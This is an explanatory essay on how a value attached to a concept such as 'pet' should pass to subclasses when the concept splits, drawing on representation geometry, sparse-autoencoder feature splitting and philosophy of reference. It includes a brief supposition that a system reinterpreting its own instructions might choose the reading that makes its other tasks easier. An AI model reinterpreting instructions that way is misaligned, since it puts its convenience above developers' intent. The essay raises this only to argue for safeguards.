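Distances between activations can also differ between two copies because later layers can compensate. If one copy doubles the first coordinate of every activation and its next layer halves it, the outputs stay the same but the distances change. Shi and colleagues prove for a simple linear network that the random starting weights can determine this stretching, and that more data doesn't remove the difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes it. Several of the theorem's predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet its assumptions.

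### What this implies for a rule based on distance

Nearly all this evidence concerns individual items, not class centers, so any conclusion about prototypes is an inference. Distances are less reproducible across models than neighbor relations, so a rule that compares distances to a prototype has less support than one that looks at which examples are neighbors.

A point's nearest center can differ between two models even if both put the distances between examples in the same order. The squared distance from a point to the center of two examples is the average of its squared distances to them, minus a quarter of the squared distance between them, so it depends on the sizes of these distances as well as their order.

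Suppose a saved dog example has squared distances of 0.5 and 2.5 to two living pets and 1.3 to each of two robot pets, and the squared distance within each pair is 1.6. The dog's squared distance is then 1.1 to the center of the living pets and 0.9 to the center of the robots, so the robots' center is closer. In a second model, let every squared distance between examples change by the formula $g$ with $t = 0.5$. The squared distances to the centers become 0.91 for the living pets and 1.06 for the robots, so the living pets' center is now closer, even though the order of all distances between examples is the same in both models.

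A neighbor rule would instead find the $k$ examples closest to the saved dog and count the living pets and robots among them. In this case, it gives the same answer in both models for any $k$. The answer can still depend on $k$, since the nearest example is a living pet but two of the nearest three are robots. It also depends on the mix of examples, because in a collection with 100 robots for every living pet, most neighbors would be robots. Developers would have to set both $k$ and the mix of examples before comparing models.

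## Where the old center lies when a concept splits

A rule based on distance can change its answer even within a single model, because a category's center depends on how common each kind of member is. Suppose the examples of "pet" include living pets and robot pets, with centers $c_L$ and $c_R$ a distance $D$ apart. If a share $w$ of the examples are living, the center of all of them is

$$c = w\,c_L + (1-w)\,c_R$$

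This holds in any number of dimensions, since the average of a group is always the weighted average of the averages of its parts. Subtracting each child's center gives the distances:

$$\lVert c - c_L \rVert = (1-w)\,D, \qquad \lVert c - c_R \rVert = w\,D$$

The parent's center therefore lies on the line between its children, closer to the more frequent one. If 90% of the examples are living pets, the center is $0.1D$ from the living pets and $0.9D$ from the robots. The margin between these distances is $|2w - 1|\,D$, so it depends only on how uneven the mix is and how far apart the children are.

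A change in the data can thus move a center in a frozen model. If the share of robots rises from 5% to 60%, the center moves $0.55D$ toward them and ends up closer to the robots. Developers can avoid this by re-measuring the center with the original examples, which keep the original mix. In the household example, all the original pets were alive, so $w = 1$ and the re-measured center is a center of living pets.

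### Three or more children

With more than two children, the most frequent child need not be the nearest. Let $w_j$ be the share of child $j$ and $d_{ij}$ the distance between the centers of children $i$ and $j$. Then

$$\lVert c - c_i \rVert^2 = \sum_j w_j\, d_{ij}^2 - V$$

where $V$ is the same for every child. The nearest child is the one with the smallest average squared distance to all the children, weighted by their shares. A child can win because it is common or because it lies in the middle.

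For example, dogs might lie at 0 on a line, robot pets at 5 and parrots at 10, with shares of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The center is at

$$0.40 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 5 + 0.35 \times 10 = 4.75$$

The old center is 0.25 from the robots, 4.75 from the dogs and 5.25 from the parrots, so the rarest child is the closest. If all three children were equally far from one another, the most frequent would again be the closest.

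### A tie under neural collapse

Frequency matters less in a classifier that has reached neural collapse, where the examples of each class gather at one point and the class centers spread out at equal angles. Suppose a network has two classes, "pet" and "appliance". Their centers lie in opposite directions from the mean of the two, with pets at 0 degrees and appliances at 180. Developers then replace "pet" with "living pet" and "robot pet" and train until the network reaches neural collapse again.

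The three centers are now 120 degrees apart. If the center for appliances stays at 180 degrees, the centers for the two child concepts are at 60 and −60 degrees. The old direction for "pet" is 60 degrees from both, so the rule does not select either one.

The tie doesn't depend on starting with two classes. If one of $K$ classes splits and the others keep their arrangement as nearly as possible, the cosine between the old direction and each child is

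$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)}$$

With ten classes, this puts both children 48 degrees from the old direction. Rotating the whole arrangement can bring one child closer than the other, but which one depends on the way the space happened to turn. In the two-class example, a 20-degree rotation leaves one child 40 degrees from the old direction and the other 80.

After the split, the saved pet examples gather at two points. By the mixture identity, a re-measured anchor is the average of those points, weighted by the share of examples at each. With four living pets for every robot, it lies one fifth of the way from the living pets to the robots. The re-measured center is therefore closer to the living pets, while the stored direction gives a tie for the same split in the same model.

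### Learning broad distinctions first

If the old network had collapsed completely, living and robot pets would have shared a single point before the split. Whether a network represents them this way depends on when it learns to tell them apart.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved this problem exactly for a simplified network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, and it predicts an item's properties, such as whether a canary can fly. The correlations between items and properties break down into separate distinctions, each with a strength $s$, its singular value. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between birds and fish because it explains more of the data.

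A network that starts from small random weights learns a distinction to within a small error $\varepsilon$ in a time of about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distinction of strength 3 takes $1.9\tau$ and one of strength 1 takes $4.6\tau$. In a network with a single layer of weights, the factor $1/s$ disappears and the times are $5.7\tau$ and $4.6\tau$. The early lead of strong distinctions therefore comes from depth. Saxe and colleagues also generated items whose properties passed down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations. Broader branches had larger singular values, so a deep network learned them first.

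In this theory, each new distinction adds an axis to the network's internal space. Before the network separates birds from fish, canaries and salmon share one point. If both are equally common, they then move equal distances in opposite directions. An "animal" center stored before the separation stays halfway between them.

While the child concepts still share a point, the network can attribute the properties of one to the other. In the four-item world, its prediction that salmon can fly strengthens at first and weakens only once it separates birds from fish. An assistant that has learned about pets in general might similarly predict that a robot dog needs food.

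A small subclass may never separate at all. For categories hidden in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues define a coherence

$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\;\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

Here the category has $K_o$ items that share $K_f$ characteristic properties, out of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in total, and SNR measures how much more common those properties are inside the category than outside it. The network learns the category only if its coherence $C$ is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence of 1.26. If the category has only 20 items, its coherence is 0.63, so the network doesn't learn it.

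The theory also defines a prototype that differs from a centroid. On the axis between birds and fish, the most typical birds are those farthest from the fish. The prototype is an average of all items' properties, weighted by their positions on this axis. Fish have negative weights, so the prototype resembles a concept direction more than the center of the birds.

Real networks are nonlinear, and even in the theory, broad distinctions don't always come first. If birds and fish are very different, that distinction can be stronger than the one between animals and plants. There is some evidence, however, that a language model learned a broad distinction first. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), Jian and Manning followed how GPT-2 small learned two classes of verbs, those that take a recipient and those that take a destination. Its predictions began to differ between the classes about 50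 training steps before they did so among verbs of the same class. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that models which store only individual examples can produce the same order, so the order doesn't prove that the abstract class comes first. The relations among kinds of harm in Olmo 3 also settled early in pretraining, so many later splits may follow distinctions a model already represents.

### Subclasses hidden under coarse labels

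Image classifiers can also represent subclasses that their labels don't distinguish. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 network on the five labels. By the usual measures, the network's representations collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes within each cluster still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

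To test how much of the original classes survived, the researchers compressed the activations to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class in two. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ten labels reached over 93% accuracy on new images, about the same as an ordinary network trained on all ten original labels. The clustering didn't use the original labels, but the researchers used them to match each cluster to a class name.

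The pairs were easy to separate because airplanes look nothing like dogs. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, only the more dissimilar subclasses stayed apart. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains remained distinct from bicycles. The separation was absent in VGG, an older network design, and varied with the training settings. An image classifier trained only on "pet" could therefore have trouble separating real dogs from robot dogs that look like them.

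The theoretical analysis in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) is consistent with this. It finds that when a network is trained on coarse labels, its detectors for subclass features end up weaker than its detectors for shared features, by a factor proportional to the number of subclasses. Each subclass feature appears in only a fraction of the examples, so its detector grows more slowly.

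Coarse labels don't necessarily make the overall arrangement of concepts worse. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained vision models on just eight classes, defined by whether an object is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. For over 80% of concepts, these models matched human similarity judgments better than a model trained on 1,000 classes did.

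Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, randomly dividing each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The network learned the 20 labels but kept the two halves of each original class closer to each other than to other classes. After a real split, the child concepts may therefore lie less than 120 degrees apart, but the old direction is still equally close to both if they move symmetrically.

### Splitting in feature dictionaries

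Splits also occur in sparse autoencoders, often without any change in the model. A larger dictionary may use several features for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that detect a word's first letter, and in one dictionary they found two for L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. The parent feature can vanish in such a split. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into commas, periods and question marks, with no feature left for punctuation in general.

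In the formal model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), each child is active on its own part of the parent's inputs but keeps exactly the parent's direction. Every child therefore has a cosine of 1 with the old feature, so the heir can't be chosen by direction alone. The children differ only in their energy, the average of their squared strength over all inputs. Their energies add up to the parent's. A child that is active more often tends to have more energy, so choosing by energy again favors frequent children.

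Absorption is a kind of split that is harder to notice, in which the parent feature remains but stops responding to some of the concept's members. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. When they removed the first-letter part of that feature's direction, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

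The cause is the penalty that keeps dictionaries sparse. Suppose the model represents every pet by a direction $u_1$ and adds a perpendicular direction $u_2$ for dogs, both of length one. A dictionary with separate "pet" and "dog" features needs both at strength 1 to reconstruct a dog, for a total of 2. It can instead use one combined feature:

$$u_1 + u_2 = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

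The reconstruction is equally good, but the total strength is only 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The "pet" feature is then active on every pet except dogs. If developers had tied protection to that feature, dogs, the most typical pets, could lose that protection.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, gives average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty to reduce both splitting and absorption. A centroid avoids the problem because developers average the activations without using a dictionary.

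### Training on refined labels

The people who maintain a data set often decide when a class splits. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) studied this case, which they called LECO, in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*. They trained a network on coarse labels, then gave it new images with finer labels. They used superclasses and classes from CIFAR-100, orders and species from the nature photographs of iNaturalist, and labels from Mapillary Vistas, a set of street scenes whose maintainers had actually revised its labels.

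The table gives accuracy on the finer classes. For Mapillary, where the network labels every pixel, the score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes.

| Training on the finer labels | CIFAR-100 (20 to 100 classes) | iNaturalist (123 to 810) | Mapillary (66 to 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network frozen, new output layer | 52.6% | 50.8% | not tested |
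| New network | 65.4% | 65.7% | 28.2% |
| Old network fine-tuned | 65.8% | 73.6% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned, also using the old coarse labels | 70.4% | 84.3% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with fine labels for all images | 71.3% | 84.5% | 31.7% |

The frozen networks could separate many subclasses, but even with fine labels for all the images, old and new, they reached only about 54% on both CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist. Fine-tuning the old network did as well as training a new one from scratch on CIFAR-100 and better on the other two datasets, so the coarse features were a useful starting point.

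The old labels help because a parent class's probability should equal the sum of its children's. Training can use an old picture labeled "road" to raise the combined probability of all kinds of road, even though the label doesn't identify which pixels are "road shoulder". Lin and colleagues also had the network guess fine labels for old images and discarded guesses that contradicted the coarse label. With both steps, the network performed nearly as well as if all the images had fine labels.

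Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, made the task harder by withholding the data from earlier tasks. Their method, MoOn, uses distillation that accounts for the split. If the old network gave a pixel a 0.9 probability of being a vehicle, the new one can give 0.1 to "vehicle" and 0.8 to "bicycle" without penalty, because these add up to 0.9. An earlier method, MiB, allows this only for new classes that split from the background class.

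The next table gives the same overlap score separately for classes that never split, classes split off as new, and classes retained by the parent. In Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, seven parents split into 19 classes over five steps. Joint training, which uses all the final classes at once, is the upper reference.

| Setting | Method | Unsplit | Split off | Retained | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
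| Cityscapes | MiB | 90.2% | 3.7% | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Cityscapes | MoOn | 90.2% | 39.5% | 37.0% | 39.3% |
| Cityscapes | Joint training | 90.3% | 61.2% | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| Mapillary, all splits at once | MiB | 27.0% | 16.3% | 17.7% | 21.3% |
| Mapillary, all splits at once | MoOn | 26.7% | 16.7% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| Mapillary, one parent at a time | MoOn | 9.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Mapillary | Joint training | 28.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 25.5% |

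Modeling the split made a large difference on Cityscapes and almost none on Mapillary. When the Mapillary parents split one after another, the model practically lost the retained classes, even with MoOn. These scores measure recognition, and neither study reports how far any class center moved.

### Incomplete splits and the billboard class

Mapillary's first version had 66 classes and its second has 124, of which Lin and colleagues used 116 for evaluation. Only ten of the old classes gave rise to new ones. The maintainers didn't publish a list of which new classes came from which old ones, so both research groups worked it out by comparing the two sets of labels for the same images. Lin and colleagues gave each new class the parent that covered most of its pixels. This works well but hides some cases where the revision combined parts of several old classes into a new one.

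A parent class can keep some of its members after a split. According to Muralidhara and colleagues, only "billboard", "traffic light" and general lane markings disappeared completely. The other parents lost some members and kept the rest, as when "road shoulder" left "road". If the departing class made up a share $w$ of the parent, and $D$ is the distance between its center and the remainder's, then the old parent's center was $(1-w)D$ from the departing class's center and $wD$ from the remainder's. The old center is therefore closer to the remainder's center whenever less than half of the examples leave.

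The old name can also stay with the smaller part of a split class. In Cityscapes, Muralidhara and colleagues split "road" off from "flat", so "flat" then meant sidewalks. Roads presumably cover many more pixels than sidewalks, so the old center of "flat" would lie closer to "road", even though the old output now represents sidewalks.

The "billboard" class became six classes of signage: advertisements, information, stores, backs of signs, ambiguous signs and others. Because no billboard class remained, Muralidhara and colleagues had to assign its output to one of the six in their experiments. They chose advertisements and give no reason. Advertisements may be the most common of the six or the closest to what people mean by a billboard, but the experiments would have run just as well with another class.

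## Giving the value to the subclass nearest the old prototype

In the billboard experiments, the researchers chose the heir by hand. The rule from the household example makes the choice by measurement: the value attached to "pet" goes to the child whose center lies closest to the old prototype. Developers who use a stored anchor would proceed as follows:

1. When they attach the value, they average the activations of a set of parent examples at a fixed layer and token position, and save the resulting vector $a$.
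2. After the split, they pass examples of each child through the new model, at the same layer and position, and compute each child's center $c_i$.
3. They measure every distance $\lVert a - c_i \rVert$ and give the value to the child with the smallest.
4. They record the margin, which is the second-smallest distance minus the smallest.

For a re-measured anchor, they save the examples themselves in step 1. Before step 3, they pass these examples through the new model and average the results to get $a$.

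In the two-dimensional pets example, the stored anchor gives the value to the robots with a margin of 4.99, and the re-measured anchor gives it to the living pets with a margin of 3.24. The stored anchor's answer is wrong but has the larger margin. A margin can indicate confidence only if the anchor and the child centers use the same coordinates, so developers have to check for drift before interpreting it.

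### How far the prototype can move

Suppose the anchor ends up at most $e$ away from where it should be. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any fixed point changes by at most $e$. In the worst case, the distance to the nearest child grows by $e$ and the distance to the next closest shrinks by $e$. The choice is therefore safe if the margin $M$ satisfies

$$M > 2e$$

For two children, let $w$ be the share of parent examples in the more common child and $D$ the distance between the child centers. The parent's center is the weighted average of the child centers, so the margin is $(2w-1)D$, and the condition becomes

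$$(2w-1)\,D > 2e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e}{D}$$

This condition is correct for a stored anchor when the developers measure the child centers in the new model. The term $e$ is the distance between the stored anchor and the one they would get by re-measuring.

In the pets example, that distance is 5.66, so the stored anchor would need a margin above 11.3, but its actual margin is less than half that.

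Developers may also want to know whether the new model gives the same answer as the old one would have given. In that case the child centers can move too. If each of them moves by up to $e$, every distance can change by $2e$, and the condition is stricter:

$$w > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2e}{D}$$

For example, two child centers of length one with a cosine of 0.70 are 0.775 apart. If a prototype of length one turns until its cosine with its old position is $s$, it has moved by $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. The cosines in the table all occur among the refusal directions that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured after fine-tuning, but a class center may drift more or less than a refusal direction.

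| Cosine between old and new prototype | Movement $e$ | Share needed if only the prototype moves | Share needed if the children move as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.891 | 0.47 | No share is enough | No share is enough |
| 0.960 | 0.28 | 0.87 | No share is enough |
| 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

A cosine of 0.891 is too low for a guarantee, even if every parent example belongs to the same child. A guarantee in that case requires a cosine above about 0.925, or above 0.981 if the children also move. The thresholds in the table are slightly too strict because the average of two different unit vectors has a length below one.

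They are also worst cases, since they assume that the anchor heads straight for the wrong child. If a rotation carries the anchor and the children along together, all the distances stay the same, and a re-measured anchor gives the old answer however large the turn. Even when the anchor moves alone, only its movement along the line between the two children matters. Let $t$ be that part of the movement, counted toward the rarer child. The choice changes only if

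$$t > \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) D$$

In 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has 1/64 of its length along any given line. A random movement of 0.47 would therefore shift the center about 0.007 along this line, and a share of 0.51 would be enough. Training doesn't move centers randomly, however. Data full of robot dogs will probably change how the model separates robots from animals, which is a change along this line. The true tolerance lies between the two calculations, and developers can find it by measuring $t$ on the saved examples.

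The philosopher of science John Norton describes the same kind of tolerance in language. In *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2017), he argues that whether a term keeps its referent when the theory around it changes depends on how close together the candidate referents are. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because coins come only in whole numbers. Among fractions, a small error can change the answer, since 22/7 and 355/113 are different numbers that both approximate π. By this reasoning, the nearest-prototype rule suits splits between well-separated subclasses. If manufacturers sold everything from plain robot dogs to living dogs with electronic implants, the candidates would be close together, and a slight drift could change which subclass inherits the value.

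### What saved examples can settle

Re-encoding the saved examples with the model that produced the child centers puts the anchor in the same coordinates as those centers. A shift or rotation of the whole space then leaves the distances between them unchanged.

When there are two subclasses and their centers are computed from the saved examples, the re-measured rule amounts to a majority vote. The center of all the examples lies nearer to the subclass that supplied more of them, so the developers could get the same answer without the network by sorting the examples into living pets and robots and counting them. The result depends on which examples they happened to collect and doesn't determine which subclass the value was about. If 60% of their pictures had come from a toy catalog, the rule would give the value to robots.

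With more than two children, the result depends on where they lie and how developers list them. Suppose dogs lie at 0 on a line, parrots at 10 and robot pets at 6. The saved examples are half dogs and half parrots, so the anchor is at 5. If the developers list two children, living pets and robots, the living pets center on 5 and inherit the value. If they list dogs, parrots and robots separately, the robots are 1 unit from the anchor, while the dogs and parrots are each 5 units away. The robots then inherit the value by a margin of 4, although no robot contributed to the anchor. Norton links crowded candidates to the view that theories construct the things they describe. Subclasses in a data set are partly constructed in this sense, because its maintainers decide how to divide the data.

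Examples also don't settle which of their features matters. Norton discusses a version of this difficulty that philosophers call the "qua" problem. Someone who points at a furry animal and says "cat" might be naming all living things, all furry things or all four-legged ones. Similarly, pictures of living pets, however many there are, fit both "living companions" and "companions of any kind". A few contrasting cases would help, such as a stuffed toy dog marked as not protected or a wild bird marked as not a pet. Developers who save examples should also save such cases and a note on why the value exists.

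### The case for typical members

The rule covers splits that nobody foresaw, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. A system that must reinterpret its own instructions might settle on whichever reading makes its other tasks easier, and a fixed calculation leaves less room for that. The calculation also takes little enough compute to run on thousands of concepts, far more than anyone could review by hand.

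The way people use words gives some support for this choice. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam calls the conventional idea of what a member of a kind is like the kind's stereotype. To count as knowing the word "tiger", for instance, a speaker has to know that stereotypical tigers have stripes. According to Putnam, most stereotypes capture features of the standard members, which is why they help people communicate. So a typical member is a reasonable first guess at what an instruction was about.

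But Putnam also says that a stereotype doesn't define the kind. An albino tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of gold includes the color yellow because the gold in jewelry usually contains copper, although chemically pure gold is nearly white. A prototype of gold averaged from photographs of jewelry would lie near the alloys. If the category then split into pure gold and alloys, the rule would give the alloys a value meant for the pure metal.

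The typical members may matter least. Suppose developers teach a household assistant to keep medicines away from children. In the training examples, 98% of the medicines are mild, and 2% can kill a child in a small dose. Later the category splits into mild and dangerous medicines. With $w = 0.98$, the old prototype lies very close to the mild subclass, and the margin is 96% of the distance between the two subclasses. The rule therefore assigns the protection to the medicines that hardly need it, with almost the highest possible confidence.

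Developers can reduce this problem by weighting the examples. If each example $x_i$ gets a weight $v_i$ for its importance, the anchor is

$$a = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, f_\theta(x_i)}{\sum_i v_i}$$

If each dangerous medicine has a weight of 100 and each mild one has a weight of 1, the dangerous medicines make up 67% of the total weight, and the anchor moves to their side. This weighting is a good fix when the developers already know what matters. But the answer then comes from their judgment of importance, and the network supplies only the distances.

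### Why there should be only one heir

A more basic objection is that the rule always chooses a single subclass. If "pet" splits into dogs, cats and parrots, and dogs lie closest to the old prototype, the rule protects only dogs, which no one would conclude is right. The rule can even withdraw protection from things the value plainly covered. If 30% of the saved examples were robots that the developers had marked as protected, the living pets inherit the value and the robots lose it.

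With each split, the value covers fewer of the original examples. If the subclass nearest the old prototype has 60% of the examples each time, the value covers only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ of the original examples after five splits.

A better version lets every child keep the value if it lies closer to the old prototype than to the prototype of any rival concept. In the pets example, with everything measured in the new model, if appliances center on (5, 0), the robots at (3, 1) are 4.24 units from the pet anchor and 2.24 from the appliances, so they lose the value. If the robots were at (1, 3), they would be 1.41 units from the pet anchor and 5 from the appliances, so they would keep it, as would the living pets. This is ordinary nearest-centroid classification applied to the child centers.

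The modified rule answers the objection about dogs and parrots, and it depends less on which subclass is most common. It also requires re-measured anchors for the rivals. It still can't distinguish subclasses that the activations don't separate. For example, if the model places dangerous medicines among the mild ones, both are equally close to every anchor.

### The source of what a model has learned

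Closeness to a prototype is a test of fit, and Evans argued in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) against using fit to decide what a name refers to. He asked instead which object is the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with the name (*Evans*, University of Washington lecture notes). "Madagascar" once named a part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it. It now names the island because people's information about "Madagascar" comes from the island. Nobody decided on this change, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) redated the decisive moment of the change from the 17th century to the 16th.

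For the pets, Evans's test would depend on where the training examples came from. It works well for the dogs and parrots. Robots lay nearest to the average, but no picture of a robot had contributed to it, so they couldn't be its source. Developers need records of their data to run the test, but not activations.

Another of Evans's cases suggests that the test can also lead to a result developers wouldn't want. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby, and the old people mistake him for Turnip. Younger residents pick up the name, and eventually the old people die. The name now belongs to the stranger if the old people passed on little about the original Turnip, but it may still belong to the man who left if they passed on a great deal. A similar shift could happen in an assistant that keeps learning from homes full of robot dogs. Robots would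 become the main source of what it has learned about pets, and the protection would gradually pass to them.

That may accurately describe the history of a name, but an anchor should prevent such unplanned changes in a value. Developers could count only the sources of the data they used when they set the value. They would still have to decide what dominance means, which Evans leaves vague, as the lecture notes point out. With text, even the source is unclear, because a sentence about a loyal dog may come from a novel.

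### The nature of the original examples

For Putnam, what a word refers to depends on the nature of its examples. When Archimedes called something gold, he meant that it had the same hidden structure as ordinary pieces of gold. If a metal passed all his tests for gold but had a different structure, he would have been wrong to call it gold. Putnam imagines showing Archimedes experiments in which such a metal behaves differently from ordinary gold. Archimedes would then have come to doubt that it was gold, even without modern chemistry.

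A robot dog might pass every test the old model had for a pet and still be a different kind of thing from the saved examples, as that metal was from gold. On this view, the distance between activations is only evidence, and the developers should find out what the original examples have in common.

The nearest-prototype rule also differs from Putnam's account when the original examples are mixed. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different chemistry, and the word covers both. If a collection of jade were 70% nephrite, the nearest-prototype rule would give the name to nephrite alone, whereas Putnam's account would apply it to both minerals because both were among the examples from the start.

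It works less well for "pet". Dogs and goldfish share no structure that wild animals lack. They are pets because of their place in people's lives, so the word may be closer to "hunter", which Putnam takes to mean simply one who hunts. People will disagree about whether a robot companion is a pet, depending on whether they think filling that role is enough or a pet must also be an animal.

Putnam holds that which properties are important depends on the speaker's interests, so structure isn't always decisive. In some contexts, one can call a plastic lemon a lemon. For the household assistant, the relevant interest is the developers' reason for the protection, which can't be determined from a center computed from pictures. If they wanted to prevent suffering, the important property is the ability to suffer, and a robot dog without it doesn't qualify. If they wanted to spare owners the loss of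 a companion, a robot dog may qualify.

### Partial reference and divided values

Perhaps the old concept never picked out one subclass. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field considered the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. In relativity, the word could mean proper mass, which is the same at every speed, or relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two differ by only 0.5% even at a tenth of the speed of light, so nothing in the older physicists' practice singled out one of them. On Field's view, as summarized in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), the old term partially referred to both.

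"Pet" may be similar. As long as every companion was alive, "living companion" and "companion of any kind" referred to the same things, so nobody had a reason to choose between them. On this view, no fact determines which one is the true successor to the old concept.

Philosophers disagree about such terms. For Norton, the answer depends on how crowded the candidates are. If they are well separated, "mass" refers to the same property in the old and new theories, because the theories agree so closely about slow bodies. If they are crowded, even that slight disagreement changes what the word refers to. He argues that people choose between these pictures according to whether they think scientific theories describe an independent reality. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, grants that scientific terms have imprecise definitions but argues that their reference is normally still determinate.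 *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language* lists harsher positions, on which a simple sentence containing a confused term is always false or has no truth value. Applying those positions to instructions would be dangerous, because "Protect pets" would stop applying as soon as the concept split, and even the living dogs that everyone meant to include would lose their protection.

If both subclasses could plausibly inherit the parent's value, one could give some of it to each. De Blanc's method of translating new states into old ones does this. It might map a living pet fully to the old state "pet", and a robot pet to "pet" with probability 0.4 and to "appliance" with probability 0.6. If a pet is worth 1 and an appliance 0, the robot pet is worth 0.4. The living pet is still worth 1, because the subclasses' values don't have to add up to the parent's.

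A graded value avoids abrupt changes. When the share of living pets falls from 51% to 49%, the nearest-prototype rule switches from one subclass to the other, while a value proportional to the shares changes by 0.02. But small values add up. In a fire, an assistant that counts each robot dog as 0.4 would save three of them (1.2) before one living dog (1). If the developers consider that absurd, they need a strict priority for living dogs, which no fractional weight provides.

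De Blanc's method has two further limits here. He requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how their states are labeled. Two children that behave alike in the model would therefore receive similar values, even if one can suffer and the model doesn't represent suffering. His search also ended in several different local optima, and he reports the best map from ten runs, but a value should not depend on where a search stopped.

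### When several readings fit the old cases

Researchers in AI alignment call it model splintering when a system moves to a finer model and an instruction phrased in the old one becomes ambiguous. Their approach is to compare the possible successors of the old value directly. Let $R$ be the old value, and let $q$ map each finer state to the old state it belongs to. A successor $R^*$ has to agree with the old value wherever the old model applied:

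$$R^*(s) = R(q(s))$$

Many successors meet this condition. The system can continue if the simple and natural ones agree about a new case. Otherwise, the value has splintered, and the system should become more careful or ask for guidance.

Suppose all the saved pets were alive. "Protect living companions" and "protect companions of any kind" then both fit every old case but differ on whether to protect robot dogs, so the value has splintered, however large the margin between the two centers. If 30% of the protected examples had been robots, "protect living companions" would be ruled out because it contradicts those examples.

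The table applies the different approaches to these two sets of examples.

| Approach | All saved pets alive | 70% alive, 30% robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest center | Living pets | Living pets only |
| Dominant source | Living pets | Living pets, if the larger share counts as dominant |
| Shared nature | Living pets, if being an animal is the important property | Both |
| Division by share of examples | Living pets get the full value | 0.7 for living pets, 0.3 for robots |
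| Agreement with the old cases | Readings disagree about robots | Both |

Developers have to make this comparison after every update, using the original examples as well as the previous version of the value. Suppose a first update leaves the assistant with the concept "companion", which seems natural because all companions so far are living things. When a second update introduces robots, "companion" extends to them without apparent ambiguity. Developers have to return to the original examples to see that "living companion" would have fitted them just as well.

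Being careful often means protecting both children for the time being. Let $p$ be the probability that the value was meant to cover robot pets, $H$ the harm of leaving something unprotected that should have been covered, and $C$ the cost of protecting something needlessly. Protecting the robots is the better choice if

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{H + C}$$

If the harm is 50 times the burden of protection, protection is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 2%. So an assistant that is 95% sure the developers had only living pets in mind would still do well to keep robot dogs out of the rain. The nearest-prototype rule leaves out both the harm and the burden, which is a serious defect in a rule about values.

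Caution also has limits. It doesn't help when the assistant can save only one of two pets. For an instruction that permits harm, such as "get rid of rats", caution means applying the instruction to fewer things, so the assistant should exclude pet rats until someone confirms that they are included. And if the assistant read every split cautiously, it would eventually be protecting so much that it could do little else.

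### Asking the people concerned

The alternative is to ask developers which subclass should get the value. They can't review every split, but they can review those with a small margin, an unstable anchor or a conflict between natural readings.

A good question describes concrete cases and the differences that matter. If we ask an owner only whether a robot dog is a pet, they may answer about what the word "pet" means. They can judge better after hearing that the robot dog doesn't feel pain but that its memory can't be restored from a backup, just as Archimedes would have judged the strange metal better after seeing how it behaved.

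It is less clear whom to ask. Putnam stresses that a community decides together what its words cover, often relying on experts, so one owner's idea of a pet doesn't settle the matter for everyone. The owner may still have the final say at home. For a product in millions of homes, the developers would presumably need a common minimum, such as protecting living animals, and could let each owner decide about the robots. Someone also has to speak for the animals, because they can't answer for themselves.

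Sometimes people have a settled preference that they have never expressed, and a few questions are enough to find it. In other cases they have no preference yet, and their answers change with the wording. More questions won't help then, because someone has to make a decision. The developers should record what they decided and why, since at the next split that record would be a better guide than the position of a center. In the billboard experiments, advertisements received the value without any such record.
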